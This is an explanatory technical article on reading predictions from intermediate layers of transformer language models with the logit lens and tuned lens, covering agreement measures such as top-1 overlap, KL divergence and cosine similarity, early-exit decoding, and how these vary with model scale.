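# Agreement between intermediate and final layers of transformer language models as model scale grows

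## What does it mean to ask an intermediate layer for a prediction?

A transformer language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary (50,257 of them in OpenAI's GPT-2). At each position in a text, it outputs a probability for every token that might come next. The model processes the text through a stack of layers, 96 of them in GPT-3, and normally only the last layer's result becomes a prediction. A short calculation can turn any earlier layer's result into a prediction too, and in some models these early predictions agree with the final one well before the last layer. Whether agreement comes sooner or later as models grow is disputed, and the answer depends a good deal on how one defines agreement and growth.

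### The residual stream and the unembedding

The model first replaces each token with a vector, its embedding. In the largest GPT-2, which has 1,558 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), this vector has 1,600 entries. Each layer then computes another vector of the same length and adds it on. If h(ℓ) is the vector at one token position after ℓ layers, and F is whatever the next layer computes, then

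h(ℓ+1) = h(ℓ) + F(h(ℓ))

F differs from layer to layer and has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier positions in the text, so strictly speaking F also depends on the vectors at those positions. A feedforward network then transforms the vector at each position separately. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total the residual stream. After ten layers, it is the embedding plus everything those ten layers added. What a layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it.

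After the last layer, L, the model normalizes the vector, which brings it to a standard scale. It then multiplies the vector by the unembedding, a matrix W with one row per vocabulary token, and so gives each token a score, or logit. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum:

logits = W · Norm(h(L))

p(token) = exp(logit of that token) / sum of exp(logit) over the vocabulary

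### Setting the later layers to zero

Because every layer only adds, the final vector equals the vector at any earlier layer plus everything that comes after:

h(L) = h(ℓ) + [F(h(ℓ)) + F(h(ℓ+1)) + … + F(h(L−1))]

Replace the bracket with zero, leave the rest of the calculation alone, and the result is the logit lens:

LogitLens(h(ℓ)) = W · Norm(h(ℓ))

The derivation follows *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023). The method comes from *interpreting GPT* (2020), a forum post by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist. It needs no training and yields a full probability distribution at every layer. *PatchLens* (2026) asks what the model would choose if it had to commit at this layer. The question is hypothetical because training required only the last layer to produce output the unembedding could use.

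Whether the lens includes the normalization can change the results. *The Hard Decision Layer* (2026) keeps it because training fitted the unembedding to normalized vectors, whereas Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the lens without it. Rescaling a vector makes the distribution flatter or more peaked without changing the ranking of tokens. But the usual normalization also applies a learned gain to each dimension, which can reorder the tokens.

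Replacing the later layers' contribution with zero relies on two assumptions. The first is that zero fairly represents "no further computation", a choice Belrose and colleagues call "somewhat arbitrary". If the later layers add much the same large vector whatever the text, the unembedding may have come to depend on that vector, and leaving it out produces an input unlike any in training. The second is that the layers share a code, so that the direction that raises the score for "Warsaw" at the final layer also does so in the middle layers. nostalgebraist imagined a model in which each layer first rotates the vector in some arbitrary way. Such a model could compute exactly what GPT-2 computes, but the logit lens would produce meaningless output. In a transformer, each layer adds to the existing vector, so a layer that adds little leaves the code largely intact. The code could still change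 gradually across layers, which is known as representational drift, and the tuned lens of Belrose and colleagues is trained to correct for this. *The Latin Substrate* (2026) restricts its readings to the last ten layers, partly because earlier readouts can be poorly calibrated.

Even where the code matches, the lens shows only part of what a vector holds. Later positions draw on the vector through attention, so it also carries information unrelated to the next token. *Contrastive Projection* (2026) compares the readouts at "Japan" in "The capital of Japan" and "The currency of Japan", where the prediction is "is" both times. Subtracting one readout from the other separates place vocabulary from monetary vocabulary in the late layers. The vectors already held this difference, but reading only the top token would have missed it.

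### One prompt through GPT-2 Medium

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, told GPT-2 Medium in a prompt that Paris is the capital of France, then asked for the capital of Poland. The lens shows no movement in either "Poland" or "Warsaw" for the first several layers. "Poland" then rises and is the top token at layer 18. It is still on top after layer 19's attention output is added, but adding that layer's feedforward output puts "Warsaw" on top, where it stays through the final layer.

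Merullo and colleagues intervened on the model to test whether this account was an artifact of the lens. They took the vector that the feedforward part of layer 19 had added and substituted it for the feedforward outputs of several layers while the model read a repeating string of unrelated words, cut off just before "China" was due. "Beijing" became the top prediction. Across the whole set of countries, the right capital came first in 21.3% of cases. This is enough to show that the vector does something like "go from country to capital", but the effect is less reliable than the China example suggests.

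The same sequence appeared in models from 124 million to 176 billion parameters, at a similar relative depth (a layer's number divided by the total number of layers) of roughly two thirds. The result covers only three narrow tasks (capitals, uppercasing, past tenses), and the comparison across models includes only prompts that the model got right. It is therefore limited evidence that size makes little difference to the relative depth at which an answer appears.

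In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) used the tuned lens to track predictions on Wikipedia passages. In Pythia-6.9B, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, the top token after the first layer was one of the ten most frequent tokens more than 75% of the time, compared with only about a third of the time for the final prediction. Later layers changed almost 80% of these early predictions. Some of those that stayed the same presumably reflect how common a word like "the" is more than any information about the passage, so a match between a very early layer and the final layer is weak evidence that the model has finished computing its prediction.

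### GPT-2, and then GPT-Neo

nostalgebraist's main example was the 48-layer GPT-2 reading the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. The earliest layers sometimes decoded to nonsense. After that came words of the right part of speech or register, and then good candidates, though not every passage showed every phase. Following "We train GPT-3, an aut", some layers continued with "oreceptor" before the later ones arrived at "oregressive". Following "model with 175", an early favourite was "million", the final prediction was a comma, and the actual text had "billion". (Agreement with the final layer is a different thing from being right.)

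When nostalgebraist compared whole distributions, the intermediate ones gradually approached the final one and often came close to it long before the last layer. The exception was an abrupt jump at the first layer, after which the readout already resembled the output more than the input. Readers objected that the measure used, KL divergence, gives different values depending on which distribution one starts from. The jump was much smaller when measured from the input, and the post now includes both versions.

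One of its cases is evidence against early agreement. The text used the phrase "when people say plasma" and then began the same phrase again. "Plasma" became the top prediction only in the very last layers, even though copying the word should be easy.

A few months earlier, *BERT's output layer recognizes all hidden layers?* (Kao, Wu and colleagues, 2020) had already applied the output layer of BERT, a model trained to fill in masked words, to each of its hidden layers. Kao and colleagues tested whether the output layer recovered the input sentence, rather than whether it predicted the next token. In most models, it recovered more than 80% of tokens at the intermediate layers. BERT-large did much worse than BERT-base, especially in its earlier layers. Kao and colleagues noted that the shared architecture could not explain this gap, because both models have the same additive connections and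 normalization.

In May 2021 nostalgebraist extended the work to models of 125 million to 2.7 billion parameters, including CTRL and the open GPT-Neo family. In the comments on *Understand IOI in GPT-Neo*, Aryaman Arora summarized the results, calling the lens "pretty decent" for GPT-2 at various sizes but "basically useless" for GPT-Neo, where every layer before the last decoded to extremely unlikely tokens. The lens worked slightly better on the larger GPT-Neo models, but still poorly.

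nostalgebraist's remedy was to keep the last layer and skip only those in between, so that the unembedding receives h(ℓ) plus whatever the last layer computes from h(ℓ). Another commenter took the notebook to show that this works. Belrose and colleagues judged it only partially successful: on GPT-Neo-2.7B, even with the last layer kept, they got nothing interpretable before layer 21.

GPT-2 and GPT-Neo overlap in size, so parameter count can't explain the difference between them. The tentative evidence on size is also mixed, since the larger BERT is harder to read and the larger GPT-Neo models are slightly easier. If we compare models from different families, we could easily mistake a quirk of one family for an effect of scale.

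### Parameters, depth and width

A "larger" model can mean one with more parameters, more layers (depth), or a longer residual-stream vector (width). The parameter count depends on depth and width. In a standard layer of width d, attention uses four matrices of about d × d numbers each, and the feedforward part, with its usual 4d neurons, uses another 8d², for a total of about 12d² per layer. For the largest GPT-2, this comes to 12 × 1,600² × 48, or about 1,475 million. The embedding matrix, which is also used as the unembedding, adds another 80 million, bringing the total close to the official 1,558 million. Doubling the depth therefore roughly doubles the number of parameters, while doubling the width roughly quadruples it.

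The two kinds of growth could well affect agreement differently. When models differ in depth, the comparison depends on whether we use layer number or relative depth. Suppose a 24-layer model reaches its final answer at layer 18 and a 48-layer model at layer 24. The larger model gets there six layers later, but earlier in relative depth (0.5 instead of 0.75), and it has 24 layers left instead of six.

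Width affects how much the vector can hold besides a prediction. It ranges from hundreds of dimensions in small models to tens of thousands in large ones, and Elhage and colleagues found that in wide models the embeddings and unembeddings mostly occupy a relatively small fraction of those dimensions. The rest are free to carry information between layers. A wider model may therefore carry more information that the logit lens barely detects, though this is a guess from the geometry, not a measured effect. Developers usually increase depth and width together, which makes their effects hard to separate.

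### Reading the middle and stopping there

Interpretability researchers care about this because the logit lens takes less work to apply than almost any other tool they have. Barez and colleagues worry that the gap between what models do and our understanding of how they do it will widen with scale. If the middle layers of a very large model decode sensibly with the model's own unembedding, anyone with access to the weights can follow a prediction as it forms. If they don't, someone has to train and check a correction for each model first. Even a clear readout shows only that information can be recovered from a layer, and the model may not go on to use that information.

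Engineers have a more practical interest in early exit, which *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs* (Wei, Du and colleagues, 2026) defines as stopping at an intermediate layer once the prediction is sufficiently confident. This saves time and money. Only the output matters for this purpose, so an intermediate prediction that matches the final layer's by coincidence is still useful. *River-LLM* (2026) defines each token's optimal exit as the shallowest layer that gives the same prediction as the final layer, and estimates a theoretical speedup of up to 3.3 times for the small Llama 3.2 1B.

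That figure is hard to reach because finding the optimal exit requires running every layer, so a working system has to guess. *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling* (2022) compares three signals for the guess: the gap between the two highest probabilities, the similarity of the vector to the previous layer's, and the output of a small trained classifier. The first signal requires decoding at each layer. In the largest GPT-2, one pass through the unembedding involves some 80 million weights, against about 31 million for a whole layer, so checking takes more computation than running the next layer. This ratio falls as models get wider. Attention creates a further difficulty, because a later token that reaches a deep layer needs the keys and values of earlier tokens at that layer, and the model has not computed them for tokens that exited early.

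Measured gains are therefore modest. *TIDE* (Jaber and Jaber, 2026) added small trained routers to two 8-billion-parameter models and raised throughput by 6.6% on the first and 8.1% on the second. While the first model was processing its prompt, 5% of tokens exited at layer 11 and the rest at layer 31 of 32. Larger models may benefit more, since Wei and colleagues find higher early-exit potential above 20 billion parameters, but they also find that this potential shrinks from one model generation to the next.

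## How is agreement with the final layer measured?

A lens decodes layer ℓ into a distribution p(ℓ), which we can compare with the final distribution p(L) in several ways. For the same pair of distributions, one measure can show agreement and another disagreement, so a claim that a model "agrees early" means little unless we know which measure was used.

### Matching the top tokens

Top-1 agreement is the share of positions in a text at which both distributions have the same most probable token:

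top-1 agreement = share of positions where argmax p(ℓ) = argmax p(L)

Gupta and colleagues report the remainder, the share of positions where the top tokens differ, as the "decision flip rate". Top-k overlap looks further down the list, usually at the top five or ten tokens:

top-k overlap = (number of tokens in both top-k lists) / k

The order within each list doesn't count, so the overlap can be perfect while the top tokens differ.

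A model's top token can change with software settings even when the weights and prompt stay the same. In *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning*, Wu and Xu (2026) tested this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 500 prompts. In 16-bit arithmetic, replacing one implementation of attention with a mathematically equivalent one changed the top token on 8.0% of prompts. These changes were concentrated where the two leading tokens were nearly tied. A few percent of disagreement between a late layer and the final one may therefore come from near-ties, and doesn't necessarily mean that the model was still computing its answer.

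### Comparing whole distributions

KL divergence takes every token's probability into account:

KL(p(L) ‖ p(ℓ)) = sum over tokens of p(L) · log( p(L) / p(ℓ) )

The divergence is measured in nats with natural logarithms and in bits with base-2 logarithms (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Because the final distribution comes first here, its probabilities serve as the weights. The divergence has no upper limit and can be very large if the intermediate layer assigns almost no probability to the final layer's most likely token.

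Take a vocabulary of three tokens. The final layer is fairly confident, with probabilities (0.70, 0.20, 0.10), and an intermediate layer gives (0.40, 0.35, 0.25). The top token is the same, but

KL = 0.70 ln(0.70/0.40) + 0.20 ln(0.20/0.35) + 0.10 ln(0.10/0.25) ≈ 0.392 − 0.112 − 0.092 ≈ 0.19 nats

Now suppose the final layer is nearly undecided, with (0.40, 0.38, 0.22), and the intermediate layer gives (0.38, 0.40, 0.22). The top token is different, yet

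KL = 0.40 ln(0.40/0.38) + 0.38 ln(0.38/0.40) + 0 ≈ 0.0205 − 0.0195 ≈ 0.001 nats

The top-1 predictions match in the confident case and differ in the near-tie, even though the KL divergence is more than 180 times smaller in the near-tie. Top-2 overlap is perfect in both cases.

The more relevant measure depends on how the next token is chosen. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so exiting early would not change the output in the confident case but would produce a different token in the near-tie. With random sampling in proportion to the probabilities, exiting early would make little difference in the near-tie, but in the confident case it would produce the third token two and a half times as often as the full model does.

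The confident case also occurs in practice. In *From Words to Amino Acids*, Siji, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026) decoded the layers of protein language models, which predict amino acids instead of words. Top-1 agreement was often fairly high in early layers and stayed roughly level through much of the network, while KL fell clearly only towards the end.

A common alternative to KL is the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence, which averages the KL divergences of the two distributions from their mean. It is the same in both directions and, as *Beyond Entropy* (2026) notes, cannot exceed log 2 (1 bit).

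### Cosine similarity, and a constant that changes nothing

Cosine similarity measures whether two vectors point the same way, whatever their lengths:

cos(a, b) = a · b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Researchers apply it to both residual-stream vectors (hidden states) and logits. The hidden-state version needs no lens, but it ignores which directions affect the prediction. Some similarity is also built in, because the final vector is the intermediate vector plus what the later layers added.

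With logits there is a subtler problem. Add the same constant c to every logit, and softmax gives

exp(z + c) / sum of exp(z + c) = exp(c) exp(z) / ( exp(c) · sum of exp(z) ) = exp(z) / sum of exp(z)

Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged but can change the cosine similarity between logit vectors. Suppose the final logits are (2, 1, 0) and the intermediate logits are (0, 1, 2), which rank the tokens in reverse. Their cosine is 0.2. Adding 10 to every logit gives (12, 11, 10) and (10, 11, 12), which have a cosine of 0.99 even though their predictions are still reversed. Cosine can also be low when the predictions are identical. For example, (2, 1, 0) and (−8, −9, −10) give the same probabilities but have a cosine of −0.71.

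Trained models have such offsets. Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg (2026), in *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining*, show that the average logit equals the dot product of the final hidden state and the average row of the unembedding. In trained models that average row tends to differ from zero, and subtracting it from every row leaves the probabilities and the loss unchanged. The offset can raise the cosine substantially. If the logits at two layers both average 10 with a standard deviation of 2, and their deviations from the average are uncorrelated, the cosine is still 100/104, or about 0.96.

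This casts some doubt on two results from Wei and colleagues. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, the cosine between intermediate and final logits was high at every layer while top-10 overlap fluctuated, and they concluded that the distribution is calibrated early. In Qwen2-7B, the cosine was low or negative through most layers even as top-10 overlap rose, which they attributed to strong recalibration near the end. But a shared offset could produce the first pattern and offsets of opposite sign the second, and the raw cosine isn't enough to distinguish these explanations from theirs. Their early-exit score is also based mainly on this cosine. When they let GPT-OSS-20B exit wherever its logits were similar enough to the final ones, it could skip only about 7% of its layers on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, before accuracy fell by more than 5%. That is hard to reconcile with a distribution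 that is nearly final from early on.

Subtracting each vector's mean before taking the cosine fixes this and turns the cosine into the Pearson correlation. The reversed logits then score −1 and the identical predictions +1. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) recommends the same step for comparing neuron activations, after finding that adding 1 to every activation stopped cosine similarity from working as a metric but did not harm the other metrics.

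Centring doesn't solve everything, because the cosine still counts every token in the vocabulary equally. He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies*, derive an approximation that shows which logit differences matter. If Δz is the difference between the two sets of logits, then for small differences

KL ≈ ½ · variance of Δz, weighting each token by its probability

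A constant contributes nothing because it has no variance, and thousands of tokens with negligible probability also contribute nothing in practice. The formula gives 0.001 for the near-tie and 0.17 for the confident case, where the exact value is 0.19. When He and colleagues removed individual attention or feedforward layers from Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, the cosine similarities of hidden states and logits stayed high except at the first and last layers, but the similarity of the probabilities fluctuated widely.

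### The layer where a prediction stops changing

All of these measures give one value per layer. The layer at which a model reaches agreement can be defined as either the first layer that matches the final prediction or the first layer from which the prediction no longer changes. If the top tokens at six successive layers are "Warsaw", "the", "Poland", "Poland", "Warsaw", "Warsaw", the first definition gives layer 1 and the second gives layer 5.

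In *Looking Beyond The Top-1*, Lioubashevski, Schlank and colleagues (2024) use the saturation layer, which is the earliest layer after which the top token never changes. They extend the definition to the tokens ranked second, third and so on. In one example from the 48-layer GPT-2, "toy" is fixed in first place from layer 44, "ball" in second from layer 45 and "ribbon" in third from layer 46. Across 60,000 tokens of news text, the top tokens tended to become fixed in order of rank. An untrained GPT-2 with random weights showed much the same order, so a regular pattern across layers isn't by itself evidence of anything the model learned.

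Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, define "settling depth" as the first layer at which the lowest JS divergence so far is at or below a threshold, normally 0.5. Taking the running minimum does not change the result, because it first reaches the threshold at the same layer as the divergence itself. A prediction that comes close enough to the final one at layer 10 and then moves away until layer 30 still has a settling depth of 10, even though the paper presents the running minimum as a strict notion of settling.

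In practice, the two definitions may often lead to similar conclusions. Gupta and colleagues recorded both the first and the last time the eventual prediction crossed a given rank, and found the same qualitative differences between kinds of word. The gap between the two is still worth checking when comparing models, because a model whose predictions fluctuate more will appear to reach agreement at an earlier layer by first match and at a later layer by saturation.

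Chen and colleagues also tried other measures in place of JS divergence. They tested whether responses are more often correct when a larger share of their tokens settle in roughly the last 15% of layers. For GPT-OSS-120B on a set of competition problems (AIME 2025), the correlation between this share and accuracy was 0.87 using JS divergence, 0.63 using the cosine of hidden states, and −0.70 using KL, so the choice of measure can reverse a finding. Some of this difference may come from the threshold, because they kept the same settings for all three measures, and a threshold of 0.5 means something different on each scale. Each correlation is also based on only five groups of responses.

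### Agreement is not accuracy

Agreement with the final layer is measured without using the token that actually comes next in the text, so it doesn't determine accuracy, which is how often a layer's top token matches that next token. Suppose the final layer is right 40% of the time, and an intermediate layer agrees with it 70% of the time. The intermediate layer's accuracy could then be anywhere from 10% to 70%. It is 10% if the layers agree wherever the final layer is wrong. It is 70% if they agree wherever the final layer is right and the intermediate layer is right wherever they differ.

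Early agreement isn't a sign of a good answer, either. Using JS divergence, Chen and colleagues found that responses with more late-settling tokens were more often correct in 30 of 32 combinations of model and benchmark. The benchmarks all consisted of hard mathematics or science questions. A larger model could therefore become more accurate at every layer and still reach agreement with its final prediction at a later layer, because the final prediction has improved too.

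### Layer number, relative depth and layers remaining

In the earlier example of a 24-layer and a 48-layer model, the larger model agreed later by layer number but earlier by relative depth. Relative depth can also conflict with the number of layers remaining. If a 28-layer model reaches agreement at layer 21 and a 64-layer model at layer 52, the larger model agrees later by relative depth (81% versus 75%) but has more layers remaining (12 versus 7).

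| Model | Layer number | Relative depth | Layers remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 layers | 21 | 0.75 | 7 |
| 64 layers | 52 | 0.81 | 12 |

The larger model reaches agreement with its final layer later than the smaller model, by both layer number and relative depth, yet it has more layers remaining after that point. This holds if it reaches agreement anywhere between layers 49 and 56, so one person could correctly report that the larger model agrees later in its depth and another that it has more layers remaining.

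Layer number is the number of successive steps the model needs. Relative depth determines what fraction of the layers an early exit could save, and layers remaining is the number that could be removed. A study that finds more redundant layers in larger models therefore does not contradict one that finds agreement at a greater relative depth.

Small differences in relative depth also need care, because they can depend on whether layers are counted from zero or one. On the HellaSwag benchmark, *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (Hu, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) places the rise in top-5 overlap at the 27th of 28 layers in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and the 62nd of 64 in the 32B version. These relative depths, 0.964 and 0.969, differ by less than one layer of either model. Dividing the raw layer indices, which start at zero, by the number of layers would have made the difference more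 than five times as large.

### Thresholds, texts and vocabularies

Which model appears to agree earlier can depend on the threshold. Suppose one model's top-1 agreement is 60% halfway through and 85% at nine tenths of its depth, while another's is 40% and 95%. The first model agrees earlier with a threshold of 50%, and the second does with a threshold of 90%. The same number also doesn't mean the same thing in every model. Wei and colleagues found that the lowest cosine of the logits at which exiting reduced MMLU accuracy by no more than 5% was 0.70 for Llama 2 7B, 0.91 for Llama 3 8B and 1.00 for Qwen2-7B. *Integrated and Cross-Architecture Interpretation of LLM Reasoning* (2026) sets a separate threshold for each architecture. That may suit each model better, but a difference between two models could then reflect only their different thresholds.

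Averages can also be misleading. If 99 positions have a KL of 0.01 nats and one has 15, the mean is 0.16, which is far from the value at any position.

The choice of text affects the result because some tokens are much easier than others. In Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3 8B, Gupta and colleagues found that when the final prediction was a determiner such as "the", it first became the top-ranked token at around layer 5 on average. Nouns, verbs and adjectives took until nearly layer 20. With those figures, the same model would average layer 11 on a text with 60% easy tokens and layer 14 on one with 40%. When models write their own text, as in the experiments of Chen and colleagues, the mix of tokens can differ from model to model. Instructions can also shift the result. Asking GPT-OSS-120B for more reasoning effort lowered its share of late-settling tokens, though the weights were identical. Chen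 and colleagues caution that the share may not be comparable across models for this reason. Hidden-state cosine seems steadier, as Wei and colleagues found that it varied little between inputs.

Measured agreement also depends on the lens. In early layers, the tuned lens tends to rank very frequent tokens first, which gives it some agreement with the final layer by chance. The logit lens gets less of this chance agreement because, as Gupta and colleagues found, its top token in those layers is usually outside the thousand most frequent.

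The scale of these measures depends on vocabulary size. If the final layer puts all its probability on one token and the intermediate layer spreads its probability evenly, the KL is the logarithm of the vocabulary size, which is 3.0 nats for a protein model with 20 amino acids and 10.8 nats for GPT-2 with 50,257 tokens. Two random top-10 lists would share half their tokens on average in the protein model and almost none in GPT-2, which is why Siji and colleagues use only the top token.

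A larger vocabulary also tends to split words into fewer tokens, and the later tokens of an answer are easier to predict. In Pythia-6.9B, the first token of a three-token fact emerged at around layer 27 on average, the second at around layer 20 and the third at around layer 12. A model with a smaller vocabulary might therefore seem to agree earlier only because more of its tokens are the ends of words, although nobody appears to have measured the size of this effect. Comparing models that share a vocabulary, on the same fixed text, avoids this problem.

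## Why does the final decoder misread earlier layers, and how do trained corrections work?

In *Jump to Conclusions*, Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues (2023) gave the 24-layer BERT the sentence "aldridge had shoulder surgery in" with the next word masked. The final layer ranked "september", "november" and "december" highest. Decoding layer 12 directly gave "cyclist", "emergencies" and "seniors", but decoding it after multiplying its vector by a matrix fitted on other sentences gave "2009", "2008" and "2010". The layer-12 vector already held the information that a date should follow, in a form the output layer couldn't use. The same correction at layer 4 gave "time", "it" and "her", so that layer probably didn't hold the information yet.

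When the logit lens disagrees with the final layer, the earlier layer may lack the information or may hold it in another format. If disagreement lasts through more layers in larger models because they compute the answer later, early exit is less useful for them. But if they only change the format later, a correction that takes little compute could recover the answer from an earlier layer.

### Missing information and a different format

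Suppose a residual stream has two entries and the vocabulary has two tokens, A and B. The unembedding scores A by the first entry and B by the second. On one text the final vector is (3, 0), so A gets a probability of e³/(e³ + 1), or about 0.95. If an intermediate layer always stores the two entries in reverse order, its vector is (0, 3), and the logit lens assigns the 0.95 to B. A matrix that swaps the entries restores full agreement on every text. But if the intermediate vector is (0, 0) on every text, no matrix can change it. A fixed correction can then only add a constant, which gives the same prediction for every text.

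A fixed map can't add information about a text to the vector it's applied to. So if a corrected readout agrees with the final layer more often than a constant guess would, the vector must contain information relevant to the prediction. If it doesn't, the information may be missing, or it may be present in a form the correction can't recover, because a linear map can only undo linear changes of format.

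Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, provide a case of this. They trained tuned lenses for two versions of OLMo-1B, a small open model. One version is "tied", meaning that a single matrix serves as both embedding and unembedding, and the other has two separate matrices. At the input layer, the corrected readout was about 9.2 bits of KL divergence from the final layer in the tied model and 7.0 in the untied one. The vector encodes little more than the current token at that point, in either model, so the tied model can hardly be short of information by comparison. Most of the two-bit gap presumably reflects what a linear map can reach. (The two models trained on different versions of the same dataset, so their final predictions may also differ a little.)

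Qwen3 models with up to 4 billion parameters tie their input embedding and output unembedding matrices, while those with 8 billion or more keep them separate. A comparison between the two groups therefore changes tying as well as size.

### What goes wrong in the logit lens

The logit lens also fails on models outside the GPT-Neo family. Belrose and colleagues found that on BLOOM, a family of open multilingual models, and OPT 125M, a small model from Meta, the lens's top token was often the input token itself in more than half the layers. This is expected in a tied model, where the residual stream starts out as the input token's embedding, which is also that token's row in the unembedding. The token keeps a high score until later layers cancel or outweigh that embedding.

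Even where the readout looks sensible, it can lean towards some tokens at the expense of others. To measure this, Belrose and colleagues averaged the lens's distributions over many positions in a dataset and compared the result with the average for the final layer:

bias at layer ℓ = KL( average of p(L) ‖ average of p(ℓ) )

A lens can score zero on this measure and still predict individual words badly, as long as it gives each token the right probability overall. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens scored around 4 to 5 bits at most layers, which means it gave tokens 16 to 32 times too little probability on average (a geometric mean weighted by how often the model predicts each token). For comparison, the final layers of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B differ by 0.0068 bits on the same measure.

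The bias sets a minimum for the disagreement. KL divergence is convex, so the divergence between two averages can't exceed the average divergence. The logit lens at those layers must therefore differ from the final layer by at least 4 to 5 bits per token on average. A constant bias would produce that much disagreement even if the layer's predictions otherwise matched the final layer's. Belrose and colleagues add that one shouldn't interpret such a sequence of predictions as a belief that responds to evidence, because anyone who knew the bias could predict the next revision.

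They also identify two ways in which the vectors themselves change. First, a few dimensions of the residual stream vary far more than the rest, and these outlier dimensions are unevenly distributed across layers. As a rough illustration of how one could spoil a readout, suppose a vector has 1,000 entries of typical size 1, and a layer raises one entry, which the unembedding gives no weight, to 300. Normalization then divides every entry by about 9.5 instead of 1. A logit difference of 5 between two tokens, or odds of 148 to 1, shrinks to about 0.5, or odds of 1.7 to 1.

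Second, the representation itself changes from layer to layer, which is called representational drift. For each layer of Pythia 12B, Belrose and colleagues computed the covariance matrix of the hidden states, which records how much each dimension varies and which dimensions vary together. They then treated each matrix as a long list of numbers and measured the cosine similarity between every pair of layers. Two outlier dimensions appear at layer 4 and dominate the comparison. With those removed, similarity falls smoothly as layers get further apart. The covariance at the final layer often differs sharply from that of the layers just before it, which is a problem for a lens that decodes every layer as if it were the last.

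Covariance is an indirect measure of format. It would change under a pure rotation, which loses no information, but also when a layer adds new information. To distinguish these cases, one has to apply a correction and measure how much agreement with the final layer it restores.

### Building the tuned lens

The tuned lens starts from the two assumptions behind the logit lens, that the later layers' contribution is zero and that all layers share a code. Belrose and colleagues relax the first by replacing zero with a learned constant vector b(ℓ), which can stand in for whatever the later layers add on average:

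W · Norm(h(ℓ) + b(ℓ))

They relax the second with a learned matrix A(ℓ), which has as many rows and columns as the residual stream has dimensions:

TunedLens(h(ℓ)) = W · Norm(A(ℓ) h(ℓ) + b(ℓ))

A(ℓ) and b(ℓ) together form the "translator" for layer ℓ. According to the documentation for FAR and EleutherAI's *Tuned Lens* software package, vectors may be "rotated, shifted, or stretched" between layers. The matrix A(ℓ) accounts for rotation and stretching, and the constant b(ℓ) for shifts. The model's own weights, including W, stay fixed.

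Keeping W greatly reduces the training required. In the largest GPT-2, a translator has about 2.6 million parameters per layer, while a new unembedding has 80 million. Belrose and colleagues found that a new unembedding took considerably more steps and larger batches to train, and often still gave worse predictions.

Training minimizes the KL divergence from the final layer, averaged over text:

average of KL( p(L) ‖ TunedLens(h(ℓ)) )

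The lens is trained to match the model's own output distribution, so correcting the model's errors does not lower its loss. Training on the actual next token could have taught the translator facts about language that the model never learned.

Each translator starts as the identity (A leaves the vector unchanged and b is zero), so training begins from the logit lens and moves away from it only as far as doing so lowers the loss. A small weight decay discourages large departures. Training runs for 250 steps of 262,144 tokens each, about 66 million in total, and a full set of lenses takes under an hour on a machine with eight A40 GPUs. When Belrose and colleagues tested the lenses on 16.4 million separate tokens, the bias fell substantially, and predictions improved in every model family they tried.

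For GPT-Neo, they kept the model's last layer in the readout, as nostalgebraist had done. On BLOOM 560M, they tried the readout with and without that layer, and the translator improved the predictions in both cases. Keeping the last layer is therefore a separate remedy that can be used together with a translator.

A tuned lens has to be trained, which adds some noise to its measurements. In *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026), the same full-size lens trained from three random seeds gave KL values between 0.039 and 0.049 at the final layer. A difference of about 0.01 between two models could therefore come from the lenses alone.

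The correction also depends on the final layer being a good target. *LatentLens* (2026) trained tuned lenses on the image positions of four models that process both images and text, then measured what share of the readouts were interpretable. The tuned lens beat the logit lens by 1.8 percentage points on one model and did worse on the other three. On one of those three, it helped in early layers but fell by 31 to 44 points in the last few. A plausible reason is that these models rarely have to predict anything at an image position, so the final layer's output there may have little to do with the image.

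### How far one translator carries

If the format changes gradually, a translator trained for one layer should work nearly as well on the next. Belrose and colleagues tested this on Pythia 12B by applying each translator to every other layer and recording the increase in loss. The increase was small for nearby layers and tended to be larger when the two layers' covariances were less similar (rank correlation −0.78). Transfer was worse from layers with the outlier dimensions to layers without them than in the reverse direction.

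The model's own layers can evidently work despite a similar mismatch, when they receive a vector in the format of one layer earlier. Belrose and colleagues deleted single layers from Pythia-6.9B, passing each deleted layer's input straight to the next layer. Only the first layer was crucial, and deleting any other barely changed the predictions. They also found that every layer's update moved the vector in a direction that lowers the loss at least 95% of the time, although the alignment was slight, with cosines never above 0.05 in absolute value.

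Translators also keep working after the model is trained further. Vicuna 13B is a chat model made by fine-tuning LLaMA 13B. A lens trained only on LLaMA was applied to Vicuna, using Vicuna's unembedding, and compared with a lens trained on Vicuna. On general web text, the two were within 0.3 bits per byte of each other, and on conversations they did not differ significantly. Fine-tuning seems to mostly preserve the format of the hidden states, at least in this pair, which makes it easier to compare a base model with its chat version.

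### The gap between the lenses in larger models

Belrose and colleagues tested whether the correction still helps in larger models by plotting perplexity at each layer for the Pythia family and for GPT-NeoX-20B, which shares Pythia's architecture, training data and code. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log probability given to the actual next token. The tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens throughout, including in GPT-NeoX-20B, and its curves varied less between models.

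Their result shows that the correction remains useful at 20 billion parameters. They don't quantify the gap at each model size, so the result doesn't show whether it widens or narrows as models grow.

The raw curves are also a poor guide to agreement, because larger models predict better at the last layer and this pulls the end of the curve down. One can correct for it. If the final layer's probabilities match how often each continuation really occurs, then

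loss of the lens − loss of the final layer ≈ average of KL( p(L) ‖ p(ℓ) )

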